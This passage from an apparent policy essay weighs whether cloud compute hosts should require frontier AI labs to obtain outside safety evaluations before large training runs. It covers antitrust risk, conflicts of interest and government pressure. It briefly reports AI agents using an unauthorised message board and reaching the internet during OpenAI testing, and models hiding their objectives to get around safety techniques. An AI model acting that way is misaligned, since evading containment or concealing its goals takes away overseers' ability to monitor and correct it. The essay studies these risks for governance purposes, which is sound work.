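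A private condition also doesn't cover labs that own their computers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly use machines belonging to their own corporate groups. If every commercial host adopted a safety condition for tenants, it would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not some of their biggest competitors. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal use as well, which would require a law because a contract between a host and a tenant can't cover it.

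If lawmakers are going to pass a law, they could require the labs themselves to run the tests. The host would still be useful as a checkpoint, because it can withhold the machines before training starts, whereas a regulator may learn of a violation months later. The host could also notice a developer the regulator had never heard of, but for the few labs everyone knows, the main benefit is the checkpoint.

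### Quick decisions by the wrong people

Hosts can act faster than legislatures. An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act appeared in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate, and the current version was still pending there in July 2026. San Francisco Compute could post a new safety condition on its website within a day, although long contracts with the big labs would be harder to change.

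Speed is less valuable if the host doesn't know what to ask for, and the hosts best qualified to judge a lab's models are usually its rivals. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have their own AI safety teams, and Microsoft tested Grok 4 within weeks of becoming worried, but all three companies also sell competing models. Oracle and CoreWeave have less reason to favour one lab's model over another's, but they have no frontier model and probably far fewer people who could judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

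Supporters of safety conditions can also point to gaps in the law. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face wasn't a reportable incident in California, but a hosting contract could have required OpenAI to report it. While legislatures debate, such contracts may be the only outside check.

The objection is that nobody chose these companies to make the rules. For example, card companies' vague rule about their reputation led a shop to hide lawful games that nobody had complained about. Musk's condition about harm to humanity is even vaguer. Heim and colleagues recommend a process for appeal and corrective action in any public scheme, and a private one needs it even more, because voters can't remove the people who run it. A host could answer much of this objection by publishing a precise rule and giving the lab time to comply, though it would still have written the rule itself.

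### Judging a competitor

A host that competes with its tenant has a reason to be too strict, because a failed safety review could delay a rival's model, while one that owns shares in its tenant has a reason to be too lenient. Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic and also own shares in it, and an outsider could not easily predict which interest would affect their decisions more.

Heim and colleagues worry more that hosts will be too lenient. They warn that a host and a lab with close financial ties have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from fast progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly limits on such partnerships.

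In antitrust law, the more familiar problem is safety rules that are too strict. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Companies that made the existing steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic at its annual meeting. Members rejected it by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to the steel companies' actions, even though the association wrote genuine safety rules that many governments adopted.

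A single host is fairly free to choose its customers, although a dominant one has to be more careful. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft set safety conditions separately, a lab can go to whichever is least strict. An agreement among them to refuse a lab would make the conditions hard to escape, but it would be much riskier legally, because competitors would be jointly shutting out a rival. They may end up in court unless a law supports the agreement.

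### When a government wants weaker rules

A government could also press hosts to make a lab less careful, and in 2026 the American government came close to doing so.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Nolan reports, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

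Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power for refusing to drop two safety rules. But Anthropic said the formal notice in March covered only the use of Claude in military contracts. The three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers.

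They then agreed to supply Anthropic with much more computing power. Its current commitments to Google and Amazon begin in April and May 2026. SpaceX, which launches military satellites, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. The hosts evidently did not think the designation barred them from renting machines to the company.

The courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was legal. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

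Anthropic was exposed to this danger because it rented from companies that also wanted the government's business, not because of safety conditions. But a formal scheme could make the threat easier to carry out. A strict version of these proposals would require every host to have a tested shutdown procedure and a direct line to a regulator, which an official who disliked a lab's rules could use to cut it off. A law that gives hosts a role should therefore state exactly what they may demand, and let a court review any order to cut off a lab before it takes effect, except in a real emergency.

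### A condition that might work

Heim and colleagues suggest that a host could ask a lab to prove that it had notified the government before releasing the machines for a very large training run. A host could ask for proof of an outside safety evaluation in the same way. The new model would not exist yet, so the evaluator would test the lab's best existing model and review its plans for the new one. The condition might read roughly as follows:

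1. Before a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, the lab gives the host a certificate from an outside evaluator. An independent body reviews this threshold every year.
2. The certificate confirms that, in the past six months, the evaluator has tested the lab's most capable model for help with weapons, hacking and escape from human control. It also confirms that the evaluator has reviewed how the lab will contain and protect the new model, and found nothing that requires a delay under the lab's own published safety framework.
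3. The host learns the evaluator's name, the date and the conclusion, but not the test results.
4. If the lab has no certificate, the host holds back the machines reserved for that run. The lab's other services continue, and so does its rent.
5. An independent arbitrator settles any dispute within two weeks.
6. The host's own AI lab follows the same rule and publishes its certificates.

This design handles the problem of expertise fairly well, because the host only has to read a certificate. It also keeps the lab's test results away from a competitor. The rule is much clearer than "harm humanity", and the lab can appeal. The evaluator applies the lab's own framework, so it doesn't impose a rival's idea of safety. But a lab can loosen its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause.

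The host could also afford to enforce the condition. SpaceX would lose billions of dollars by evicting Anthropic, but a host that holds back some machines while still collecting the rent loses almost nothing. In the earlier model, this greatly raises *p*, the chance that the lab loses its machines if it refuses.

The cost to the lab would depend on whether the evaluator finished before the machines were ready. If it did, the lab would pay only for the tests and its staff's time. A delay could leave the chips idle, and at the rents that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX, 100,000 chips idle for half a month would cost roughly $190 million to $420 million. The contract should therefore let the lab apply for the certificate months in advance.

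A lab could still stay below the threshold at each host by splitting its training between Google and Amazon. To detect this, each host could send the lab's total chip hours to the evaluator, who would add them up. This should reduce the antitrust problem, because the hosts would not have to share customer information with each other. Even then, a lab could describe training as something else, and with today's mix of methods a host might not be able to prove otherwise.

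The condition is less effective when labs can switch hosts. If only Amazon adopted it, Anthropic could train its largest models on Google's chips and use Amazon's to serve customers. A government or standards body could publish a model clause that each host was free to adopt, which would be legally safer than a private pact. But some hosts would decline, and a lab in a hurry would go to them. Only a law could reliably prevent that and enforce the sixth term against Google's or SpaceX's own lab.

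The clause would give little leverage to an official who wanted Anthropic to allow autonomous weapons, because it doesn't cover what the lab lets its customers do. The official could still try to influence the list of acceptable evaluators, so neither the host nor the government should control it alone. He could also ignore the clause and threaten the host's military contracts, which no agreement between a host and a lab can prevent.

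The greatest weakness may be the evaluation. Nike's suppliers learned to pass audits without treating workers much better, and a lab that chose and paid its own evaluator could probably find a lenient one. A common fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to labs would help. But even an honest evaluator might miss problems. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its own ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An outsider with less time and access would find measuring alignment even harder.

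The condition also wouldn't have applied directly to the Hugging Face attack, because that happened while OpenAI was testing models it had already trained. But it might have helped indirectly. OpenAI staff knew by late May that agents were using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. If OpenAI had been open with its records, an evaluator who reviewed its containment in June, before the next big training run, might have asked about that.

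A host could most easily add a clause requiring outside tests when a lab wanted more machines, since the lab would then have a reason to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic already invite outsiders to test some models before release, so they might accept the clause with little resistance. It would change little at first, and would matter most if one of them later decided it no longer had time for outside tests.
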